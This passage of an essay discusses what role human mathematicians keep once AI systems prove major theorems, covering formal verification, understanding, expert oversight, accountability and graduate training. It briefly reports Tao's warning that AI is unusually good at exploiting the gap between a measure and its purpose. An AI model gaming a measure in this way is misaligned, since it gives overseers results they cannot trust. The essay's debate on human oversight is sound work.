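For now, people have to do much of the work of comparing formal statements with informal ones. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that the match between the two still requires "human verification", because today's translations are unreliable. This reason for human checking would disappear if machines came to compare statements as reliably as experts do, so the need for it is transitional.

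The person asking a question, however, has authority over what it means. If Erdős were alive, he could say whether he meant "exactly" or "at most" without reading Lean, and a machine that used the other reading would be working on a different problem. For most established conjectures, the intended meaning is already in the literature, so nobody would need to be asked. This part of the role is therefore a structural requirement, but a small one, and it belongs to whoever wants the question answered, whether or not they are an expert.

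That person also has to know that the machine has described the formal statement correctly, and a machine that mistranslated the statement might make the same mistake when describing it. One safeguard is to ask for consequences that Lean has checked. Artificial Wasteland backs its account of the Riemann statements with 32 small theorems, including one showing that the hypothesis would be false without the clause about negative even numbers. Someone still has to understand these theorems, but each is easier to judge than the definitions behind it.

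Even a faithful formal statement can leave out part of what people want. If the question is "What is the smallest number with property P?", a solver could answer "the smallest number with property P". Lean can accept this once someone has shown that such a number exists, even though the answer gives no new information. *Formal Conjectures* leaves it to either mathematicians or AI systems with "genuine mathematical reasoning capabilities" to judge whether an answer is meaningful.

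Definitions raise a similar issue, since two can be equivalent but one can be much better to work with. Avigad and colleagues say that part of the joy of formalizing by hand is finding that they can adjust a concept to make it more elegant or better suited to their purposes. A translator that reproduced every existing definition exactly would never make such a change, and mathematicians would still have to decide which concepts to use.

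## Understanding proofs and choosing questions

When two definitions are equivalent, mathematicians prefer the one that is easier to work with, because they expect to keep using it. They want theorems to be true and to help people think. The Fields medallist William Thurston gave the best-known statement of this view in his 1994 essay "On proof and progress in mathematics". He wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, and that they are not trying to meet an "abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". Tao (2026) quotes the passage in *Mathematics in the age of AI* and considers it just as relevant today.

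Thurston had seen what can happen when one prover gets far ahead of everyone else. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it. He didn't think he had exhausted the subject. His papers had given readers his results but not the thinking behind them. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought, and many people joined him.

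### What mathematics is for

Etingof and Gerovitch list four functions of mathematics:

1. discovering fundamental truths about the universe
2. forming part of human culture and of people's understanding of the world
3. providing tools for applications
4. developing people's minds and their ability to think analytically

The second and fourth need people who understand mathematics, because both are about what happens in people's minds. The third often doesn't, since a tool can work for someone who doesn't know why it works. Whether the first does is disputed. Etingof and Gerovitch say that finding truths should expand human knowledge and understanding, not just produce more theorems. Timothy Nguyen would presumably disagree, since he would welcome machines that find truths even if people can't follow them.

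Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon, thinks that even practical uses of mathematics depend more on understanding than they seem to. In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, Avigad (2025) argues that people use mathematics to work out what they want and to reason with one another about how to get it. He worries that they will instead ask AI for conclusions and accept them as if from an oracle.

### What a person who understands can do

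"Understanding" is a vague word, but we can define it as the ability to explain why a theorem is true, generalize the argument, apply it, and find where it would fail.

The first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. This theorem is easy to check with algebra. If it holds for n, adding the next odd number gives n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², so it holds for n + 1 too. Someone who pictures a square of dots growing by one L-shaped layer at a time can do more than someone who has only checked the algebra and knows that the theorem is true.

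- Explain it. Going from a 3 × 3 square to a 4 × 4 square takes 3 dots along one side, 3 along another and 1 in the corner. That makes 7, the fourth odd number.
- Generalize it. A cube grows by layers of 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots, so the first n numbers in that sequence add up to n³.
- Apply it. The odd numbers from 21 to 39 fill the space between a 10 × 10 square and a 20 × 20 square, so they add up to 400 − 100 = 300.
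- Find the weak point. The layers have to start from a single dot. Without it, 3 + 5 + 7 = 15, which isn't a square.

Klowden and Tao write that a good proof in a research paper shows readers how the assumptions lead to the conclusion, which steps contain the main ideas, and which are routine. This helps readers judge whether the method would work elsewhere. It also makes the proof more robust, because someone who understands the strategy can often fix an error such as a wrong sign. A system trained only to produce correct proofs might write what they call "odorless" ones, which meet every formal requirement but teach readers very little.

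By this definition, a machine that can do all four things also understands, so the case for keeping people involved can't rest on machines' lack of understanding.

1. One aim of mathematics is for people to understand it.
2. A person understands a proof only if that person can do these things, whatever a machine can do.
3. So no machine can achieve this aim in people's place.

The second premise follows from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. It does not require people to be better than machines at mathematics. Klowden and Tao reject the idea that human intellect has a permanent special status, and compare the change they expect to the Copernican revolution. After people learned that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, they still cared about it more than about other planets.

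In the first premise, understanding is "one aim", not "the only aim". If it were the only aim, a proof that nobody understood would be worthless. De Toffoli and Duede come close to that position in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They point out that an intelligible proof lets a mathematician believe a theorem without trusting anyone else, since anyone with the training can in principle check it. An unreadable proof takes that away, which is a real loss. But "empty" goes too far, because people now know the Riemann hypothesis is true, which they had wanted to know since 1859.

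### Proofs that people could and could not use

OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations shows that mathematicians can accept a proof while understanding little of it. Avigad and colleagues had little doubt that the proof was correct, because it came with a Lean formalization, but they found the prose "mostly incomprehensible". Such a reader can report that a fluid may reach unbounded speed, but can't say whether the method would work for another equation. Specialists had a head start in understanding the proof because its general strategy came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

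Formal code doesn't necessarily help readers either. When the company Math Inc. produced its sphere-packing formalization, another team was already formalizing the eight-dimensional case by hand. The team soon found it easier to throw away the company's code and start again, still with plenty of help from AI, than to clean up the code. Avigad and colleagues conclude that a formalization of a theorem nobody doubted has value only if people use it to do more mathematics. They have a stake in this view because they build formal libraries, but their experience with the code is good evidence for it.

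They single out two AI results that mathematicians did build on. One is OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Gowers and others published remarks explaining the idea behind it. The other is Anthropic's work on the zeros of the zeta function, apparently an August paper by Levent Alpöge and R. Furman. This work shows that more than two thirds of the non-trivial zeros are simple and lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. A simple zero is one that doesn't repeat. For example, x − 1 has a simple zero at 1, while (x − 1)² has a double one.

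The follow-up was quick. The references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) include a new proof by Lamzouri, from early September, and an October paper by Knausgård that raised the proportion from 66.67% to 67.35%. Finding a second proof and then a stronger result fits the definition of understanding, though it is slightly weaker evidence than it would have been two years ago, because mathematicians can now use AI for the follow-up too. The work also remains useful after November, since the Riemann hypothesis puts all these zeros on the critical line but doesn't settle whether they are all simple.

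Avigad and colleagues found most of the papers in OpenAI's October release impenetrable. But according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts had worked through one of the most important within two weeks, the proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis follow from a result of this kind. The proof introduced no new concepts, and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

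Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered some of those ideas, so they were unusually well placed to read it. So how readable an AI proof is depends on its readers as well as its text. Active specialists will soon explain a famous result close to their own work, but a minor result may go unexplained. Tao says that the database of Erdős problems already holds dozens of AI proofs, many probably correct, and that in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it.

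### Explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof Alpöge released on 20 November is a harder test, because it came without a paper. A few days later, Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and gave the length as 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

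People can already follow the outline of the argument, though. An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into 14 components and separates one hard estimate from the better-understood steps around it. Here is the argument with many details left out.

1. A zero with real part β makes certain sums over the primes swing up and down by about x^β around the number x. If some zero had real part 0.6, the swings near x = 10^20 would be about 10^12.
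2. The hard estimate shows that, over long stretches of numbers, a suitable combination of these sums never rises much above x^0.5. Near 10^20 that is about 10^10, a hundred times lower.
3. So no zero can have real part 0.6, and the same reasoning rules out every value above 1/2.
4. The non-trivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2. None lies to the right of the line, so none lies to the left.

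The mystery is in step 2, where the estimate uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For x near 10^20, a chain would have about ten billion lifts. A mathematician who knows the outline can explain part of the proof and apply the theorem, but can't yet say why such chains work or where else they might work.

Many people are trying to find out. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of refereeing that a psychiatrist wrote with AI, lists some of the first attempts. Two days after the release, Michael Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, which reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Two days after that, Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, with a human-readable proof as one of its goals. According to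 Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

The next day, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that leaves a single arithmetic bound unproved. The number of missing pieces had gone from thirteen to one, but that count is a poor measure of progress because the one missing piece can be the whole hypothesis, as in "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then it is true." Holtz's derivation will have made the proof easier to understand if the remaining bound has a readable proof.

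Readers of Grigori Perelman's preprints on the Poincaré conjecture had to understand the argument to find out whether it was right, which took several years. Because readers already know the new proof is correct, they have one less reason to study it, but they also won't spend years on an argument that turns out to be wrong.

Fukui calls the gap between knowing and understanding an "understanding debt", and says people must close it because methods spread only through human minds. That claim about methods is no longer quite right. During the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI used an AI tool to carry useful ideas from one group of agents to another. If a later system uses long chains of theta lifts to prove something else, the method will have spread without anyone understanding it. People would still have to study it if they wanted to understand it.

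### When truth is enough

Many people who use a theorem only need to know that it is true. For example, a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis would make a well-known test for prime numbers conclusive. If a number n passed the test with every whole number up to 2(ln n)², n would be prime. For a 100-digit number, this would take at most about 106,000 short calculations. A program could rely on the result even if nobody could explain the proof.

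Tao replies to this kind of objection that many applications become possible only after mathematicians have fully digested a theory. He describes a slow process he calls canonicalization, in which people restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, connect it to related results and teach it to students. He considers this the most valuable stage, and notes that AI systems learned from the textbooks it produced.

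History supports Tao, but in the past only people applied mathematics. Aaronson conceded that anyone happy to leave applications to AI no longer has this reason to understand a theory. The argument from understanding is then secure only for people who want to know why, and for the functions of mathematics that concern people's minds.

### If machines explain better

At present AI often explains proofs badly. Tao finds the same imbalance between routine and hard steps that Abouzaid and colleagues saw in First Proof, and adds that AI-written papers rarely place a result among earlier work. He expects this to improve, but he also worries about prose that is too smooth. People writing up a proof tend to leave traces of the parts they found hard, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Tao illustrates this with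 a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered in notes when he was young and very frustrated. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

A machine could learn to do much of this. It could mark the hard steps and describe its failed attempts, which Tao says current systems mostly hide. The difficulty of Bourgain's paper helped a reader who was talented and stubborn enough to persist, but it may have put off others who would have done better with a clearer text.

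So people are needed to explain proofs only temporarily, if at all. But better explanations from machines don't refute the argument from understanding, since people still have to do the learning.

### Readers or overseers?

A more serious difficulty is that the argument shows only that mathematics needs readers. Millions of students have understood Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without helping to decide whether mathematicians should accept it. People could likewise keep understanding mathematics while machines chose all the questions and checked and accepted all the proofs.

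Tao would make understanding a condition of acceptance. He suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that mathematicians should regard a proof no human can explain as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified. This would give readers the power to delay a proof's acceptance until someone could explain it.

The rule would have withheld publication, and some of the credit, until somebody could give the talk. People could still have believed the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November, since "incomplete" doesn't mean "doubtful". The rule seems a reasonable way to reward explanation, but it isn't logically necessary, and a community that mainly wanted true theorems could do without it. Under Tao's rule, the overseeing part of the mathematician's role would be permanent because mathematicians chose to make it so.

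Understanding also supports oversight less directly. Someone who can find the weak point of an argument can question a machine's assessment of it, which matters if people want experts as a safeguard. Choosing sensible questions is also hard without knowing what earlier answers made possible.

### Can people keep up?

Even if people want to understand AI's mathematics, there may be too much of it, or it may be too hard. In *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026), who has worked at OpenAI, expects that people will still be able to understand it. He points out that universities routinely teach undergraduates quantum mechanics and general relativity, which took brilliant people hundreds of years to reach. New abstractions made this possible by condensing much earlier work into a few concepts. He believes AI can compress its findings in the same way.

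The early signs for the Riemann hypothesis are encouraging, since Sernau and colleagues soon cut the formal proof to a small fraction of its original length. Shorter code isn't necessarily clearer, but nobody could have explained the original in full.

Proofs can be compressed only so far. In any formal system strong enough for arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs, and no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. Such theorems could include ones that people care about, and no abstraction within the same system would make their complete proofs short enough to read.

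An abstraction that helps one generation may also make mathematics harder for another to understand. Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, quotes a 1964 letter in which the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel, then in his sixties, wrote of his disgust that the abstract style of a book by Serge Lang had made Siegel's own results "unintelligible". He feared that such abstraction would destroy mathematics by the end of the century. Instead, later number theorists grew up with the abstract style. That supports Barak's view, but those number theorists had decades to adjust, whereas OpenAI released 722 papers in a day.

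Barak concedes that people may not follow every step of a proof, just as they don't check a computer's multiplication of two large numbers. In terms of the four abilities, they might still be able to explain the proof in outline and apply the theorem, but they would be less able to find the proof's weak point, which could lie in a step they had skipped. This partial understanding would keep much of mathematics in human culture, but it would be a poor basis for checking machines' proofs.

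### Predicting what will matter

Klowden and Tao explain that until recently, proofs took so much effort that mathematicians spent it on problems their community found interesting, and few had to ask what "interesting" meant. Machines can now settle far more questions than anyone will read about, so somebody has to choose the questions more deliberately.

Etingof and Gerovitch expect that ranking questions will need people, but also that AI may do it better. Whether these expectations are compatible depends on what "ranking questions" means. It can mean predicting which questions experts will find important or deciding which questions deserve people's attention and money.

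Models may well learn to predict what mathematicians will care about. Citations, textbooks, prizes and seminar programmes record what they have cared about so far, and a model can look for patterns in these records as it does in proofs. Models can also find uses for a theory that an expert has missed. Helmut Hofer gives an example in *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (Hofer, 2026). While writing the paper, he asked an AI model whether his calculus for spaces of changing dimension might be useful in AI. The model pointed him to a paper he hadn't known, which already used that calculus to design neural networks. He now has a sharper question about which other parts of his theory might help. This is one anecdote from someone recommending his own way of working with AI, but people once got this sort of suggestion only from a well-read colleague.

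Long-range prediction is much harder for anyone. In 1940 the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to find one for many years. Barak notes that number theory now underlies public-key cryptography and that GPS depends on relativity. A model that predicted in 2026 what would matter in 2060 might do better than Hardy, but people would have to wait until 2060 to find out. Barak therefore thinks it unwise to replace human researchers with AI soon, even if AI could produce the same value.

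Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a funder supports the questions a model rates highly, more people will work on them and cite one another, which will make the questions look important. Tao warns more generally that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and that AI is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it was meant to measure.

### Deciding what to pay for

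If Braverman is right, even perfect predictions would not settle what to do. Suppose an institute has 1,000 hours of expert time and two possible projects that would take 600 hours each, so it can do only one. A flawless model predicts that the first will produce a method that 2,000 engineers use, and that the second will let 200 number theorists understand something they have wondered about for years. The institute should choose the first if it gives one engineer's use and one number theorist's understanding the same weight, but the second if it gives the understanding more than ten times the weight. The model can predict what will happen under each choice, but the right weight depends on whose interests count and how much, which isn't a further fact about the future.

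Hofer describes the real problem in similar terms. Computing power, energy and the time needed to check and understand arguments are all finite, so somebody has to judge what is worth doing. He wants there to be people who can explain and contest those judgements. He also wants mathematicians to be free to disagree about what is important, and he doesn't want any measure of immediate usefulness to decide the future of pure mathematics.

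A machine could also propose the weights, perhaps by surveying everyone affected and calculating a fair compromise. Avigad's example of a town that needs a bridge suggests why this would be difficult. The mayor can get a design from ChatGPT, but the town still has to consider whether it wants footpaths or more room for lorries, which residents will gain or lose, and how much harm to the river it will accept. People often don't know what they want until they have argued about such things, so the machine can't simply look up their preferences. It could help with the arguing and point out consequences that nobody had considered.

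The town could also let the machine decide. That would still be a decision about whose judgement to follow, and the residents could later regret it and reverse it. If they couldn't reverse it, the machine might still choose well, but they would no longer be directing the work. Deciding what mathematics is for is therefore a structural requirement of human oversight, while predicting its importance is not.

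The people who choose the questions need not be mathematicians. OpenAI's staff, who controlled the computers, chose the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing about a rival, and Tao observes that the AI industry's finances reward results that a company can demonstrate and quote. Public funders, engineers and students also have interests in mathematics. For now, mathematicians can offer them expert advice on what it would take to answer a question and what an answer would make possible. Even if machines come to give that advice as reliably, mathematicians will still have a claim to be heard, because they are among the people who want to understand the answers.

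## Responsibility and independent human expertise

People who let a machine make decisions can take that power back later only if some of them can tell when its decisions are bad. Koberda uses this point to argue for keeping mathematicians. His argument doesn't require mathematicians to be better than machines or to catch many mistakes.

1. AI should answer to human interests.
2. It can do so only if some people can evaluate its output and decide when to trust it.
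3. Having access to AI doesn't give people that ability, which takes years of training.
4. Experts retire and die, so each generation has to train the next.
5. So society should keep training mathematicians, however good machines become.

The third premise is based on the observation that someone with little expertise can now get AI to write a sophisticated proof, but finding a subtle mistake in it may take an expert.

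The first premise is a value judgement that most people share. *Navigating the AI crisis* rejects the rival view that society should divide its budget for mathematics among people, computers and even planks of wood according to how much truth each can produce. Someone who held this view would give nearly the whole budget to machines, but would still have a reason to pay for some human experts as insurance if the machines might one day go wrong without anyone noticing.

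### Epistemic redundancy and the airline pilot

Koberda calls this insurance epistemic redundancy. Experts give society a source of judgement besides the machine, so people can question its output and sometimes overrule it. Similarly, an airliner may carry three speed sensors so that its computers can ignore one whose reading differs from the other two.

Koberda's main comparison is with airline pilots. An autopilot can do much of the work of flying safely, but airlines still depend on highly trained pilots to supervise it and take over when necessary. He admits that nearly all such analogies are imperfect, and he gives no figures on how often pilots rescue a flight or how well they keep their skills.

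The comparison works in one important respect. Pilots need to fly by hand mostly when the automation fails, and by then it is too late to learn. In 2009 ice probably blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The spare sensors didn't help because ice could affect all of them at once. That left the pilots as the backup, but French investigators found that they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off.

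Mathematics differs from flying in ways that affect how many experts society needs. An autopilot usually sounds an alarm when it disconnects, but nothing signals that a theorem is false, so someone has to look for errors. Mathematicians usually have much more time than pilots, however. They can stop relying on a doubtful theorem for months while they investigate, so they don't need an expert on duty for every proof. Taking over from the machine can also be harder in mathematics, because a pilot can land the plane without the autopilot, while a mathematician who rejects a machine's proof may be unable to find another.

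A fire service may therefore be a better comparison. Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematicians to one, calling them an "intellectual reserve" that society maintains for emergencies. They argue that nobody can predict which expertise people will need or create it instantly, and that experts keep it only by constantly using it. This supports keeping experts in many fields, though not necessarily as many experts as universities employ now.

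### Accuracy and accountability

Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than any person, somebody has to be accountable for the ones it does make. Its accuracy does not determine who has a duty to explain a wrong answer, correct it and pay for the damage.

Elliptic curves show why this can matter outside mathematics. As Kakaes notes, mathematicians studied them for centuries as a curiosity, and they now make secure web browsing and bitcoin possible. Suppose a company adopts a new family of curves because an AI-generated theorem rules out a shortcut for attackers. Without the shortcut, breaking a key would take about 2^128 steps. If the theorem is false and the shortcut takes only 2^64 steps, an attacker who can do a trillion steps a second would need about seven months instead of 10^19 years.

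Whoever published the false theorem should withdraw it and warn the people who relied on it. The company has to replace the keys, tell its customers and perhaps compensate them. Somebody should also find out why the checks failed and change them. If a false theorem about stress in steel had led to a weak bridge, these duties would be much the same, except that the engineer who approved the design might lose their licence.

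An AI system could do much of this work, such as tracing every product that uses the theorem and writing replacement code. But it can't owe anyone that work as a person or firm can. It has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose, and customers can't sue it. Its developer may have retired it by the time anyone finds the problem. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers when they turned out to be wrong, and nobody expected the model to answer for them.

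Part of this difference comes from law, which can change. Legislators already treat firms as legal persons, and they could require each AI system to have an insurance fund to pay for its mistakes. Injured customers might then be paid faster than they are by some firms. But people would still have to decide what the fund owed and whether to keep using the system, unless they handed those decisions to machines too.

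The argument from accountability also gives less support to a permanent role for mathematicians than they might hope. A firm could accept liability for a theorem that none of its staff understood, much as an insurer covers ships it can't sail. It would want advice on the risk, and for now some of that advice has to come from mathematicians. But the accountable party must be able to pay, explain and make changes, none of which requires it to know number theory.

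### Approval without understanding

The most damaging objection to Koberda's argument is that experts may keep their authority after they lose the ability to judge. Musser's *When AI Can Do It All, What Will Be Left* quotes the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He's prediction that "Mathematicians become priests to oracles." Such mathematicians would pass on the machine's answers without being able to test them. If 990 of a machine's 1,000 theorems are right and an expert signs all 1,000, then 99% of the signed theorems are right, the same as without the expert. The signature could even do harm by making readers think that someone had checked the theorems.

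An expert's approval means something if the expert would probably have refused had something been wrong. Whether the expert would have refused depends on what they are vouching for.

| What the person vouches for | What the person must be able to do | What should lead to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof is valid | Run several checkers and interpret the results | A checker rejects the proof, or the proof uses an extra axiom |
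| A formal statement says what was meant | Read Lean and know the definitions | A condition is missing |
| An informal proof works | Follow the argument and test its weak points | A lemma has a counterexample |
| A theorem fits a practical use | Know the theorem's conditions and the device or design | The device doesn't meet one of the conditions |

The volunteers who certified the Riemann hypothesis proof did the first two of these tasks. They didn't need to follow the argument for their approval to be informative, because they would have refused if a kernel had rejected the code or the statement had been wrong. But their approval gave no information about whether the proof contained a good idea.

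Koberda wants more than this, because he doesn't accept a Lean certificate as a substitute for understanding. In his view, mathematicians must keep a sense of when someone has proved a claim, grasp how arguments fit together, reconstruct details when necessary and recognize nonsense. That standard is reasonable for an ordinary paper, but nobody could have met it for the 17 million lines released in November.

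Partial competence can still be useful. Suppose an expert can't read a whole informal proof but can pick 20 of its 1,000 steps at random and work through each one. If 100 of the steps are faulty, the expert has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only one step is faulty, the chance is 2%. Sampling can therefore help people notice when a machine's proofs have become generally unreliable, but it will usually miss a rare mistake.

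An expert who can't do even that should decline to vouch for the proof. The expert may still advise on how far to rely on it, which Koberda counts as part of the job. For example, a safety agency could refuse to use an AI-generated theorem in a design unless the theorem has a formal proof and engineers have tested its predictions. Advising on such a policy requires knowing how AI systems and proof checkers fail, and depends less on being able to follow each proof.

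The objection therefore doesn't defeat Koberda's argument, but it does mean that some of the experts society needs may know more about testing systems than about any field of mathematics. As proofs become harder to follow, honesty will require experts to say exactly what they have checked.

### Could other machines be the backup?

If society mainly wants an independent check, another AI system might provide one. For formal proofs, machines already provide better redundancy than people, since several separately written kernels can check every line. For informal proofs, an AI reviewer from another company offers some independence, since its errors only partly overlap with the prover's.

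Machines can share a weakness, though, as the speed sensors on Flight 447 did. Developers train competing models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so one blind spot could affect them all. This is a reason to include people as well as machines, but it doesn't prove that people will always be needed. Human experts who learned from the same teachers also share blind spots, as the Italian school of geometry showed, and developers could build systems that work differently from one another.

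Access is another concern. Coda Story reports a fear among mathematicians that AI companies could restrict models to a few users or make them too expensive if mathematics comes to depend on them. A university that rented both its prover and its checker would then lose both at once. Models that universities could run on their own computers would reduce this risk without requiring more mathematicians.

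Someone also has to decide what to do when two AI systems disagree about an informal proof. A third system could break the tie, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the vote. A government minister who knows no mathematics faces the same problem when two professors disagree, so the need for people to decide doesn't show that human experts are more accurate than a third AI system.

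It does show what would happen to Koberda's first premise if nobody could question any of the machines. AI would answer to other AI, and people could only hope that the arrangement served them. Koberda says that a society whose members receive correct answers but can't criticize or understand the systems behind them has given up part of its "epistemic self-government".

His argument thus gives two reasons for keeping experts, and one may outlast the other. Experts are insurance against error, but that need is transitional, because a varied set of machines might one day do the job as reliably. Experts are also a means of self-government, and that need is structural, but only for a society that wants to govern itself in this way. Few people ask to understand the mathematics behind their phones, so mathematicians can't assume that the public wants this.

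### How people lose skill, or never gain it

Both reasons depend on experts who are able to judge, and using AI may weaken that ability. Koberda distinguishes two ways of handing work to a machine. Productive offloading removes drudgery or frees attention without weakening the competence that judgement depends on. Premature offloading hands over a task that would have taught the person that competence.

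Whether a request to AI is productive depends on who makes it. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) is by an established mathematician who uses AI to prepare teaching notes, proofread exams, draft papers, and prove and formalize new theorems. That is productive if the mathematician can still judge the results. A first-year student who asks AI to prove a homework problem may get a correct proof but miss the practice that the homework was for.

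Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found this effect in an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than classmates without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, they did 17% worse than those classmates. A second version, which gave hints that teachers had helped prepare, largely avoided this harm.

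Trained people may lose skill too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The comparison was not randomized, so something else, such as the doctors' workload, may have changed at the same time.

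Neither study involved research mathematicians. The evidence about them is mostly opinion. Musser, for example, describes an audience poll at the Heidelberg forum in which people worried that students who rely on AI were failing to acquire core skills. Koberda acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI offers a shortcut to expertise, or exactly which tasks students must first do for themselves. He thinks finding out will take experiments and many years of experience.

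### Examinations and theses

Universities can't wait for that evidence, because their students are already using AI. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) recommends keeping the existing exams but changing some of the questions. Timed qualifying exams, which students must pass before moving on to research, would normally remain AI-free. Perhaps 20 to 30 percent of each exam would test judgement, for example by asking students to find the flaw in a proof or supply a missing condition.

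In one of his sample questions, a student considers a sequence of functions that approach a limit at every point. The student claims that if the areas under the functions also approach the area under the limit, then the functions approach the limit uniformly, meaning that the largest gap between the function and the limit shrinks to zero. The examinee has to judge the claim and, if it is false, give a counterexample and a similar theorem that is true.

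The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, are a counterexample to the claim. They approach 0 at every point below 1 and stay at 1 when x = 1. The area under xⁿ is 1/(n + 1), which approaches 0, the area under the limit. But the largest gap between xⁿ and the limit doesn't shrink. At x = 0.999, where the limit is 0, x¹⁰⁰ is still about 0.9. The converse, that uniform convergence on a bounded interval makes the areas converge, is a theorem.

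Such a question is roughly like a simulator exercise for a pilot. The student faces a plausible failure in safe conditions and has to respond without AI. In an oral exam, the examiner can also ask where a proof uses a certain condition, or what the student would try if the method failed.

Glickenstein would use the thesis defence to test "mathematical ownership". Students who used AI would have to explain what they used, checked and threw away, and defend every mathematical claim independently. He prefers this to rules about AI use, which work only if students obey them. A student who breaks the rules may still write a perfect thesis, but will struggle when an examiner removes a condition from the main theorem and asks what goes wrong.

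Koberda supports giving the defence more weight, but only as one piece of evidence among several, because personality, language, disability and nerves all affect how people perform in an oral exam. He also proposes an independent mode of training, in which students work without AI on whatever they need to learn to do themselves, and an augmented mode, in which they may use AI aggressively for research.

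In Koberda's independent mode, students would put AI tools aside for some exercises, as pilots switch off the autopilot in training, and then go back to using them. This doesn't require mathematics to reject AI, so it answers an objection that Barak raises in *Math after AI*. He argues that mathematics can't survive as an academic field by rejecting AI, because anyone who cares about its applications can't ignore what AI discovers.

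Koberda still expects most theses to contain a substantial mathematical contribution. Etingof and Gerovitch would go further and accept a thesis that proves no new theorem, if its ideas, questions or connections are original. They also propose small labs in which students discuss a problem together and take notes before their teacher asks AI to respond. The students then divide up the response and check it. Thinking about the problem first should help them stay independent of the AI's answer.

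These proposals are sensible but untested. Nobody knows whether a student who can find a planted error in a one-page proof will find a real one in a 60-page proof. Universities also cannot design their training around the mistakes of current models, because those mistakes may disappear before a student who starts now finishes.

### Who will want to become an expert?

Training can preserve expertise only if people apply for it and stay afterwards. In October 2026, three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. Almost all the respondents answered before OpenAI's mass release on 6 October.

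About 70% of the survey's respondents said the probability that they would continue in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9% said it had risen, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. He also reports that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected tenure-track jobs to become harder to get, and that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, though only 8% had decided to.

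Romero says this is what a dying field looks like, but he concedes that the question measured a change in people's expectations, not what they will do. It also didn't measure how much those expectations changed. Suppose 100 people each began with an 80% chance of staying, and the chance then fell for 70 of them, rose by 5 points for 9 and stayed the same for 21. About 77 of the 100 would stay if the fall was 5 points and about 52 if it was 40 points, but the survey's main figure would be the same in both cases.

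The sample was also voluntary, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Intentions to stay in a field can also fall sharply for reasons other than AI. *Before the Exodus?* reports a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists after changes to US science funding in early 2025. The share who said they were likely to stay in academia had dropped by 22 percentage points in six months, to barely half. Funding worries may therefore account for some of the mathematicians' pessimism, although most of them named AI as a reason to reconsider.

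According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), more than half of the respondents would rather leave than do research that consisted only of digesting and explaining AI's proofs. Some already do this kind of work, though not by choice, because professors send them AI-generated proofs to check. A society that wants to keep independent mathematicians as a safeguard will probably have to let them do mathematics they enjoy, and accept that much of it will not be checking.

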